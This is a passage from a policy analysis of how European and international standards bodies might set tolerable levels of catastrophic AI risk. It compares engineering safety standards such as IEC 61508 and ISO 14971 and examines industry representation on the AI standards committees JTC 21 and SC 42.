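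The best argument for such a bargain is that developers cannot know in advance what a jury will consider careful. After 400 deaths, almost any threshold looks reckless, even one that independent experts thought strict. A company facing this uncertainty may spend its money on lawyers or keep a useful model off the market. Bisconti and Galisai add that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof of safety, and assessors would struggle to compare the results. Legal protection would also give developers a reason to adopt a demanding standard they could otherwise ignore.

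But a standard that gives complete protection from liability removes the financial reason to do more than it requires. At $10 million per death, an attack that killed 400 people would cost a liable company $4 billion. If the $1 million filter reduces the chance of such an attack by 1 in 2,000, it saves the company an expected $2 million in damages and is worth installing. A fully protected company would pay no damages with or without the filter, so installing it would only add $1 million to its costs.

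Legal protection also gives developers more reason to influence the committee. A developer with an expert on it would know that loosening the pass mark from 45% to 60% could reduce its exposure to lawsuits as well as its compliance costs. Article 40 requires participants in European standardisation to seek balanced representation and to promote investment, innovation and the competitiveness of the EU market. A committee could cite the second requirement to support a lenient figure.

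The threat of lawsuits deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. At the same rate, a pandemic that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of damage, far more than any developer could pay. A safe harbour therefore gives up less deterrence for the very worst disasters than it seems to. Because lawsuits do less to deter these disasters, society also depends more heavily on the threshold being right.

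Legislators could keep most of the certainty while giving up less. They could protect a developer that followed a standard from fines but not from claims for compensation, or deny protection to one that knew of a danger the standard missed. In the example, the developer would lose protection under the second condition because of its trial. Lawmakers would therefore also need to require such trials, since companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid them. Stronger protection would be easier to defend if elected legislators had chosen the acceptable level of risk themselves.

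Tying protection to the documents Colorado named would not solve this problem, because NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 describe how to manage risk but let each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A developer could follow both, decide that a 1 in 100 chance of a mass-casualty attack was tolerable, and still claim the protection.

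## What safety standards say about tolerable risk

Long before anyone wrote a safety standard for AI, those in other fields left others to decide how much risk is tolerable. ISO and IEC have published standards for machines, chemical plants and medical devices for decades. Several of the most influential explain how to reach a tolerable level of risk without giving a figure for it, and they differ on who should supply one.

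### Society's values in ISO/IEC Guide 51

ISO and IEC give their committees common instructions for writing about safety, called Guide 51. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

Under this definition, a committee cannot determine what is tolerable from engineering alone, because it also has to know what society values. The Guide gives no method for finding that out. It lists knowledge that a committee should gather, such as accident data, studies of human behaviour, feedback from users and legal requirements, but does not mention asking the public or a parliament how much risk they would accept. It also lets committees consider cost-effectiveness and technical feasibility, without ranking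 them against society's values. A committee could therefore justify a lenient level by citing cost, or a strict one by citing social values.

Under the Guide, a committee can assess specific, known hazards itself, for example in a product standard that manufacturers use to show they have obeyed the law. Otherwise, the manufacturer identifies and assesses the hazards. In both cases, drafters must aim for a tolerable level of risk.

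Some committees therefore do choose levels of tolerable risk, usually without stating a probability. The Guide recommends requirements that a tester can verify, such as a maximum stopping distance for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h. A committee that allows six metres instead of four accepts that the machine will hit more people, even though the standard contains no accident rate. Under the Guide, drafters need only "consider" recording the reasons for their decisions, so readers may never learn why the committee chose six metres.

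A 60% pass mark on a biological-weapons test would be a level of this kind. Engineers understand well how a machine runs somebody over and have records of it happening, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model's test score relates to deaths in a pandemic. It is therefore doubtful that this counts as a known hazard that a committee could assess by itself. The Guide also warns that a lack of past incidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

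### A worked example with IEC 61508

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as a sensor and valve that cut off the supply to a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It assigns each safety function one of four reliability grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding. For a function that rarely has to act, the grade depends on the probability that it fails when needed.

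Suppose the pressure in a reactor becomes dangerous 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years, and the reactor explodes if the safety function then fails. Somebody has decided that the tolerable rate of explosions is 1 in 100,000 a year. A draft of the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), gives the formula for this case:

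maximum probability of failure on demand = tolerable accident rate ÷ rate at which the hazard arises

Here that is 0.00001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.0005, so the function may fail at most 5 times in 10,000. According to the bands in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a guide from an industry group, this requires SIL 3. The answer changes with the tolerable rate:

| Tolerable explosions per year | Maximum probability of failure on demand | Grade required |
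|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10,000 | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 in 100,000 | SIL 4 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 5 in 1,000,000 | More than one system may claim |

Every row uses the same reactor and formula. The standard supplies the formula and the bands, but somebody else has to choose the row. The current edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), states that it does not specify the SIL for any safety function.

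IEC did set one limit, shown in the last row. Engineers cannot claim a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 for a single system that rarely has to act, because the drafters thought relatively complex systems could do no better at the time. This rule limits how much safety an engineer may claim and doesn't set how much danger the public must bear. Engineers are well placed to make that kind of judgment. An AI standard could similarly limit how much confidence a developer may place in any one safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions.

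The calculated risk also depends on the assumptions used. The 61508 Association calculated that a pressure protection system reduced risk by a factor of 777. When it allowed for more failures with a shared cause, and for yearly tests that miss some faults, the factor for the same equipment fell to 295. In the reactor example, the system would allow an explosion about once in 39,000 years on the first calculation and once in 15,000 years on the second. Neither meets the limit of once in 100,000 years, but if the limit were once in 20,000 years, the system would pass on the first calculation and fail on the second.

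### Who supplies the tolerable rate

According to IEC, the tolerable rate depends on national law and on criteria from the organisation that uses the equipment. The standard lists other considerations, including guidance from regulators, agreements between the parties, and the views of people exposed to the hazard. In the 1997 draft, which was more openly political, IEC wrote that society determines tolerable risk, taking account of "societal and political factors". IEC suggested that one way to find a figure was for regulators, the organisations creating a risk and the people exposed to it to agree on a tolerable frequency for each kind of accident.

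Both editions also list industry standards among the factors to consider, and state that national and international standards are becoming more important for deciding what is tolerable. This is partly circular, because one committee leaves the company to decide the tolerable level of risk, and the company may then look for that level in another committee's standard.

A third edition should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. For this part of the standard, Genorma's *IEC 61508-5 ED3* lists only updated references and alignment with the other parts, so companies and national law will probably still have to supply the rate.

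The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) expects an organisation's management to define its own tolerable risk criteria, but British law also requires the organisation to reduce risk to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company can refuse a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It treats yearly risks below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and the ALARP test applies between these limits. IEC describes the same three zones in an annex to its 1997 draft, but without the figures.

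The HSE's limits grew out of a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the HSE publish guidance on tolerable risk for public discussion, which it did in 1988. Parliament never voted on the figures, but they came from an agency that answers to ministers, and anyone could read the reasoning for free.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted its safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of prompt accidental death, and operating the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. The choice of 0.1% was a judgment, since no calculation could have shown it was the right share. The average American's yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000,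 so the first goal corresponds to about 1 in 2 million a year.

Engineers then turned the goals into numerical benchmarks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff use an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 for severe damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. An AI committee would be doing similar work if it had to turn the level of risk a parliament considered tolerable into a test score. The nuclear engineers, however, could analyze an accident as a combination of failures in pumps, valves and pipes, many of which had known failure rates.

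These figures mostly concern the risk to one person. Public bodies may also adjust a limit to the number of people exposed. Billarand's (2021) presentation on ISO's view of tolerability gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does this for chemicals that cause cancer. For accidents that kill many people at once, IEC describes limits drawn as a line on a graph, which shows the maximum tolerable frequency of accidents with at least a given number of deaths. With a steeper line, this frequency falls faster as the number of deaths rises.

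The HSE's 2001 document supplies one point for such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years at a single industrial site. A regulator could extend a line from that point to accidents that kill 50,000 people. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for such an accident is once in 5 million years. If it falls with the square of the number of deaths, the limit is once in 5 billion years. The HSE did not intend its figure for disasters on this scale, but the example shows that an apparently technical choice about the slope can change the limit a thousandfold. According to IEC, the slope depends on how averse "the organisation" is to large accidents. That may fairly describe who draws the line for a chemical plant, but for a pandemic it would let one AI company decide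 how much risk everybody else faces, based on its own attitude to mass death.

### Medical devices and "as far as possible"

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. A manufacturer's top management must define a policy for choosing the criteria, taking account of regulations, relevant standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' concerns.

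European law turned out to allow less freedom than the standard. CEN and CENELEC issued a European edition in 2012, EN ISO 14971, with the body of the 2007 international text unchanged. New annexes listed seven points on which that text fell short of the EU's medical device directives. Three of them concerned the level of risk:

- the standard let manufacturers disregard negligible risks, but the directives required them to reduce every risk;
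- the standard let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable, and therefore needed no further reduction;
- the standard allowed them to stop at "as low as reasonably practicable", which takes cost into account, but the directives required them to reduce risks "as far as possible".

Suppose a €40 sensor would halve the already small chance that an infusion pump delivers a fatal dose. Under the standard's test, a manufacturer could leave out the sensor if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the annexes' interpretation of the directives, the manufacturer could not leave it out because of cost. A company that followed only the body of the standard therefore lost the presumption of conformity on that point.

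Manufacturers reasonably complained that the stricter test had no obvious end, since a company that added one sensor could always add another. The private inspection bodies that certify devices published their own interpretation in 2014. Legislators settled much of the matter in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, where they defined "as far as possible" as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. A manufacturer can therefore leave out a sensor that would make the pump less reliable, but the definition doesn't address whether it can leave one out because it is expensive.

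The dispute is partly encouraging for AI thresholds, because legislators overrode an international committee with four words and without calculating a probability. But the Commission had already cited an earlier European edition with the same looser text, and checking the finished standard against the law did not catch the conflict soon enough. For a time, companies could therefore gain the presumption of conformity by applying a test that the law did not allow.

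The AI Act could produce a similar dispute. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and it also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. A committee that allowed providers to leave out a feasible safeguard because of its cost would repeat the mistake in ISO 14971.

### Risk to whom? ISO 31000 and the AI standards

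ISO's *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, is a general guide for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. It says an organisation should specify how much risk it may take, using criteria that reflect its own values, objectives and resources. The organisation should also consider its obligations and the views of people its decisions affect, but those people do not set the criteria.

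Under the guide, for example, an organisation can avoid a risk, make it less likely, share it through insurance, or increase it to pursue an opportunity. These options make sense for a retailer deciding whether to open a shop abroad. For an AI company whose model could help someone start a pandemic, insurance might prevent bankruptcy but would not prevent any deaths, and most of the opportunity would belong to the company.

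ISO and IEC built their AI guidance on this general approach. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI and keeps its concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001, from later that year, contains requirements that auditors can check. Under it, an organisation must set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, and it must assess how its systems could affect individuals and societies.

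| Text | What "risk" means | Who decides how much is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability and severity of harm | The committee or the manufacturer, in light of society's values |
| IEC 61508 | Probability and severity of harm | National law and the organisation using the equipment |
| ISO 14971 | Probability and severity of harm | The manufacturer, within the law |
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | The organisation |
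| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect of uncertainty | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Probability and severity of harm | Not stated; in practice, the provider first |

Finding out how often companies use this freedom to write lenient criteria would require inspection records or studies of what certified companies do, because the text of ISO/IEC 42001 contains no such evidence. An auditor might challenge criteria that seemed reckless, and a customer or insurer might insist on stricter ones. But a company could also hold a certificate and ignore its own criteria between audits.

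Differing definitions of risk help explain why the European Commission would not accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management duty. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that there were "foundational differences" in the concept of risk but did not explain them. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

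Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and that it would probably lose its lead over a rival if it waited six months for better safeguards. If risk means the effect of uncertainty on the company's objectives, both the attack and the lost lead are risks, and management can weigh one against the other. Under the AI Act's definition, only the attack is a risk. The difference may be smaller in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess effects on people outside the organisation. But it lets them decide how much weight to give those effects.

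JTC 21's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, has to follow the European concept of risk. The Commission's request calls for a continuous process to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this concept, a company cannot offset possible deaths against its own market position by calling both risks. This gives the public some protection, but it does not determine how many possible deaths are acceptable.

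### No agreed error rate

A committee that wanted to set a tolerable level of risk for AI would find little agreement to draw on. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand, but the Act doesn't specify the values. Tamponi and colleagues found that the Act's rules on robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when its inputs change, also set no metrics or thresholds for acceptability.

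Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, examined the AI Act's requirement for an "appropriate level of accuracy". They report that scientists generally lack consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates across different uses of AI. They expect the European standard on accuracy to describe procedures and leave the important choices to providers, whose decisions regulators can then review. Some Chinese standards set numerical pass rates, though mainly for prohibited content.

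The main example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could be right about 99.8% of the time by always answering "no cancer". A filter meant to detect people planning a biological attack would have a similar problem. If one user in a million had such plans, a filter that never flagged anybody would be useless despite being 99.9999% accurate.

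Developers can instead measure how many cancers the program misses and how often it raises a false alarm. They then have to decide how many unnecessary examinations to accept to avoid missing one cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider this a value judgment, and note that some people object to putting a patient's death on the same scale as a health service's efficiency. A biological-weapons filter involves a comparable choice between stopping more attackers and refusing fewer legitimate questions from vaccine researchers.

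After choosing a measure, a developer still has to decide what score is good enough. The most convenient comparison is current practice. A program that replaces a dermatologist should perhaps do better than the average dermatologist, while one that helps family doctors decide whom to refer could be useful with a lower score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that if an AI system does something entirely new, there is no such comparison, and the developer has to judge directly whether the possible harm is acceptable.

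Catastrophic misuse is between these cases. A laboratory has a starting point, because it can measure how much more a model helps novices than a search engine and textbooks do. But somebody still has to decide whether that added help is tolerable, and the fact that search engines are legal does not show that it is.

The lack of consensus is a good reason to leave thresholds out of general AI standards for now, but a weaker reason to let developers set them. If experts disagree because they lack evidence, a developer will often lack it too, and if they disagree about values, a developer has no better claim than anyone else to decide.

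### When nobody can estimate the probability

IEC 61508 can divide the work neatly in the reactor example because the frequency of dangerous pressure is roughly known. The same formula can be applied to a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping with a biological attack. Suppose a parliament has decided to tolerate a successful AI-assisted attack at most once in 100,000 years. Some experts think a capable group will make a serious attempt once in 500 years, and others think once in two years. The safeguard may fail 5 times in 1,000 attempts on the first estimate, equivalent to SIL 2, but only 2 times in 100,000 on the second, equivalent to SIL 4.

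Parliament has set the tolerable rate, as the division of labour requires, but the requirement now depends as much on the experts' guess about attackers as on parliament's decision. If a committee chose the lower estimate, it would in effect loosen the requirement 250-fold without changing parliament's figure.

The probability that a safeguard fails is no easier to estimate. An attacker can keep rewording a question until the model answers, whereas pressure in a reactor is not deliberately directed at a weak valve. If a filter fails 5 times in 10,000 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from each refusal.

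Engineers already face part of this problem with software. IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn part, from systematic failures, such as a programming error. A second identical computer protects against a worn part but does little about a programming error, since both computers run the same program. Engineers can estimate the probability of random hardware failures reasonably well, but IEC accepts that, in general, nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures.

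The standard therefore prescribes methods of design, testing and management for each safety function. A company that meets all the requirements may claim to have achieved the target probability, even though nobody has measured how much systematic failures contribute to it. Engineers could hardly use the standard for software without something like this, but the stated probability then depends on judgment about whether the prescribed methods work. IEC bases that judgment on practical experience in industry.

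An AI standard could copy this approach by defining grades of safeguards, each with required tests, access controls and monitoring. Developers and regulators would then know what to do without having to agree on the probability of a pandemic. But there is no comparable experience from which to estimate how often catastrophes would happen with these safeguards in place, so calling a set of them "equivalent to 1 in 100,000" would imply false precision. A committee could honestly say that one grade was stricter than another, or that its safeguards had withstood a certain number of hours of attack by expert testers.

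Bisconti and Galisai accept that the likelihood of hazards is hard to estimate for new AI models. Where no threshold is known, they suggest that standards require developers to release a system in stages, with safeguards and monitoring for early signs of trouble. That should work for problems that appear often enough to notice, such as a medical model that gives poor advice to one patient in 500. Staged release is less useful against a danger that only a few skilled attackers would exploit, because the first 10,000 users may include none of them. A developer also cannot withdraw an early release if it has published the model's weights, the files needed to run the model.

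ISO recognises in its general guide that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe. It recommends combining several methods of analysis. This may reveal more about the uncertainty, but an organisation still needs a rule for what to do when the methods disagree. If one method gives an estimated 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and another gives 1 in a million, choosing whether to act on the average or the worse figure means deciding how cautious to be.

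Legislators could still choose the level if they expressed it without using a probability. For instance, a law could require the strictest grade of safeguards for any model that enables novices to complete a specified share of the steps needed to make a pathogen. Legislators would choose the share, and a committee would define the steps and the trial for testing models.

If legislators gave the committee only a tolerable probability, the committee would largely determine how strict the rule was by choosing its assumptions about attackers and safeguards. The standard might still appear to take the level of risk from parliament, as IEC 61508 takes it from national law.

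## Who sits on the committees: counts, surveys and an official inquiry

A committee can tighten or loosen a risk threshold by choosing the assumptions behind it, so it matters who employs the members. Two virologists might honestly disagree about how often attackers will try to misuse a model, but one who works for the company selling the model has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying, counted those it could find and reported in January 2025 that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. JTC 21 then surveyed its experts. According to the European Commission, the survey showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half.

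### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) relies mainly on LinkedIn. The researchers searched the site for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users' posts described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles, for a total of 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities or think tanks, and 13 civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups.

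The researchers acknowledged that their list was incomplete and that they could not confirm every membership, but they saw no reason to suspect a bias in who reports membership online. I doubt this. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. A count based on LinkedIn may therefore overstate the share of members who come from business.

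The missing names are a bigger problem. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If the true number was 200 and all 143 people were among them, the researchers missed 57. Business would have had 39% of the experts if none of the 57 worked for business, and about 68% if all of them did.

JTC 21's survey went to the whole committee, but nobody has published the details. The committee's inclusiveness task group, which a trade union representative chairs, sent out the questionnaire on 14 March 2025. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, it asked about members' origin, gender, skills, the interest they represented and the time they spent. JTC 21 circulated the results internally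 in August. The newsletter promised a summary in its next issue, but the November issue did not contain one. The main public evidence is a single sentence in the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, which gives neither the number of replies nor the size of each group.

The survey's result could depend heavily on who responded. Suppose JTC 21 had 250 experts, 150 of them from business. If 30% of the business experts and 60% of the others answered, there would be 45 replies from business and 60 from everyone else. Experts from outside business would make up 57% of the replies but only 40% of the committee. Members who care about inclusiveness seem more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, but this is a guess without the response figures.

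### Where the consultants go

Both counts could be right even if every expert had answered the questionnaire, because the categories were applied differently. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies. In the questionnaire, experts stated which interest they represented, and a self-employed consultant might reasonably have answered "independent".

That choice is enough to reverse the majority. Suppose none of the 65 people outside companies and consultancies represented business. If 7 of the 24 consultants called themselves independent, business would fall from 78 people to 71, just under half of the 143. If all 24 did, its share would fall to 38%.

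Neither label shows who pays the person it describes. A consultant might work for a hospital one month and an AI developer the next, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. If so, those consultants are wrongly labelled "independent", but outsiders cannot find out how many there are.

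The Commission has relied on both accounts of the membership. In January 2025, before the survey, it accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and defended this as natural for highly technical work. A year later, it cited the survey to the Ombudsman without explaining whether the membership had changed or its earlier statement had been wrong.

"Business" is also a broad category, and a German maker of medical devices may want different rules from an American developer of large models. US corporations had nearly a quarter of the company representatives on Corporate Europe Observatory's list, or about 13 people, the same number as civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four each. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one person on the list. The count therefore supports the claim that business had a majority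 among the members found, but not that a few large technology companies did.

### Members and drafters

The evidence that large technology companies dominate the committees comes from interviews. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards, several of whom spoke anonymously. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Another expert had seen people from seven countries voice similar opinions, and later realised they had the same line manager.

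A campaign group chose these interviewees, and nobody can check the anonymous stories, but some people who spoke under their own names agreed with parts of them. Camille Dornier, who had followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries who worked for the same company defending each other's comments. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can.

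Headcounts don't measure this difference in effort. Suppose 10 company employees each spend 20 hours a week on a standard, and 30 other members each spend two. The company employees are a quarter of the members but put in 77% of the hours. JTC 21 could calculate the actual share from its questionnaire, which covered time spent.

Counts of registered experts can overstate how many people do the work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* lists India's experts on SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The first four people listed are in the group that writes foundational standards. All four had said that they intended to contribute, but two had since stopped responding.

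In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to finish six of its most delayed drafts in small groups of "already active experts". Some members objected, according to ETUC, and the chair prepared a plan that took their concerns into account. Small groups are a sensible way to finish a late text, but they favour people whose employers had already given them time to take part. The full working groups could still comment, though a 60% pass mark is harder to remove from a draft than to add.

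### National committees

The people who vote on a European standard answer to national bodies. Each body forms its position in a "mirror committee" that follows the European work. Some national bodies publish the members of their mirror committees, so the counts for these committees rest on better evidence than the count for JTC 21.

| Committee | Basis of the count | Business | Academics | Civil society |
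|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 people, mostly found on LinkedIn | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| JTC 21 | Its own survey; number of replies unpublished | Apparently less than half | Not published separately | Not published separately |
| France | Published list | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | Published list of 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
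| Netherlands | Published list of 52 | 30 people (58%) | Not given | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches listed |
| ISO committees generally | A 2004 study | About half, including consultants | Less than 10% | 3% |

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of the national committees, but anyone can check its counts against the published lists. Business has a majority on the committees in three countries with large or well-organised standards bodies. The same may not be true of other CEN members, and the bodies that publish their lists may be more open than the rest.

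Governments often do little to widen participation. In the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), 8 of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in standardisation. The wider review received 210 valid responses. The Commission reports that about 55% of the responses from national stakeholders came from businesses and their associations, 11% from trade unions and 10% from consumer associations.

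Official reporting depends heavily on the bodies it is meant to check. EU law requires CEN to report each year on how it involves stakeholders, and CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 report through an online survey of its own national members.

### The international committee

ISO and IEC publish no breakdown of SC 42's members by employer. The committee's chair told the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), in *Speaking the same AI language starts with standardization* (2022), that 35 countries had voted on the draft of its AI terminology standard. The chair also said that academics, regulators, ethicists and lawyers had taken part as well as technologists. That list doesn't show how many people came from each group, so engineers could have far outnumbered ethicists.

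When Corporate Europe Observatory published its study, SC 42's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm. The convenors, who lead the working groups and decide when their group has reached consensus, included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. Sources who knew both committees said that JTC 21 was more diverse and that large technology companies filled almost all the places at SC 42, but there is no published count to test this.

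Consumer groups and unions find it particularly hard to take part at the international level. The organisations that EU law recognises in European standardisation have no automatic right to join SC 42, and attending both committees would roughly double their costs. None of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person, so ETUC reported on it from the documents.

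Standards written by SC 42 can later become European standards. About 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of ISO or IEC texts in December 2023, by the two bodies' own count. A company that had little success in JTC 21 could therefore try to get a pass mark into an international standard and then argue that Europe should not diverge from it.

### Did business change the text?

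An expert who worked on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, for the AI Act's quality management duty. The Microsoft employee who had edited that standard at SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

The companies lost on the main point. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, kept what fitted the AI Act and wrote a separate standard, which became EN 18286. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously in October 2025. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, though they offered no proof. ETUC reported that JTC 21 also accepted a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in its own right, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions. The Commission is unlikely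 to cite that version because it has already judged the text unsuitable for the AI Act.

The international definition of risk, which would have let companies weigh harm to people against lost profit, is better evidence of influence. According to the same expert, nobody at SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 looked at it with the AI Act in mind. The companies may not have had to argue for the definition, because a committee made up largely of businesses could easily find it natural. If so, SC 42's membership shaped the text without lobbying that a researcher could observe.

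A company probably has the most influence over a standard when the first draft is written. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, has said that work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so those who already have an internal policy can shape how the draft approaches the subject. A developer with its own biological-weapons test could offer that test as the starting text. Other members might then spend months arguing over whether the pass mark should be 60% or 50%, without asking whether the test's questions measure the right danger.

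A researcher could trace influence more directly by comparing successive drafts with the comments on them. The draft on AI risk management drew more than 1,300 comments, and the one on quality management more than 1,100. But the share of each participant's comments that the committee accepted would be a poor measure of influence. If a company submitted 300 comments and a charity 20, and the committee accepted 60% of each, the company would have changed the text 180 times and the charity 12. The researcher would also have to distinguish punctuation fixes from changes to a risk criterion.

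No such study of JTC 21 appears to exist. CEN's rules restrict working documents to the participating bodies, and the code of conduct limits what experts may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes that code as a general promise not to disclose other participants' identity or employer. The fuller version in the Commission's reply applies only to the use of information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Even under that version, an expert would still have reason to hesitate before revealing which company proposed a pass mark.

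### The 2022 change to the voting rules

EU legislators have already acted against corporate votes at ETSI, the telecommunications standards body where companies vote directly. In its February 2022 standardisation strategy, the Commission complained that some multinationals had acquired more votes there than bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. It later left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, reportedly because it thought American and Chinese companies had become dominant there.

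Parliament and the member states agreed on a remedy in October 2022, as EUbusiness' *EU agrees upgrade for European standardisation system* (2022) reported, and it became Regulation 2022/2480. When the Commission requests a standard, only the national standards bodies of the EU and the European Economic Area may now take three kinds of decision:

- whether to accept or refuse the request;
- whether to start the new projects needed to fulfil it;
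- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

This was a substantial change for ETSI, because companies such as Huawei and Apple can no longer vote on whether to adopt a standard that the Commission has requested. It mattered less at CEN and CENELEC, where national bodies already held the votes. The main effect there was to give the final say to members from the area.

The rule does little to balance industry against the public, because it reserves the votes for national bodies without specifying who must sit on their mirror committees. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. A delegation head must present the position agreed by the national committee, not a personal one, but the head also helps form that position and has some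 freedom in how firmly to defend it.

The German, French and Dutch national committees can together block a European standard, so a company that persuaded all three could stop a strict pass mark without casting a vote. A consumer group could do the same, but few have staff in all three countries. The rule also leaves the working groups, which write the text that the national bodies vote on, open to experts from any company.

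The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes some academics' proposal for a "twin track", in which the Commission could preside over the drafting of standards for digital laws. The academics accept that the present system works well for making products compatible and for basic health and safety. A Commission official chairing the work on a catastrophic-risk threshold would answer to a public institution, but would still depend on the companies' experts for much of the evidence.

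### What the EU pays for

The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that could not otherwise afford to take part in standard-setting. The European Commission reports average yearly grants of €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC for consumers, €833,000 to ECOS for the environment and €366,000 to ETUC for workers. The grants total about €4.2 million a year, and 39% of that goes to the organisation representing small businesses.

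These sums cover every subject from toys to hydrogen. If an expert costs €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's whole grant would pay for fewer than four people to cover them all. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi described combining members' feedback while attending meetings as a full-time job. Access is another difficulty, since one non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to JTC 21's documents.

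The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs, and that their participation in technical work has increased. Their involvement in JTC 21, the AI committee, partly fits the finding on participation. ANEC has experts in every working group, but ECOS mostly monitors the work without joining technical discussions. Someone from Small Business Standards convenes the group that writes the standards on risk management and quality management, where any discussion of a tolerable level of risk would probably begin. The convenor represents small firms, which may distrust large developers but also have good reasons to want rules that are cheap to follow.

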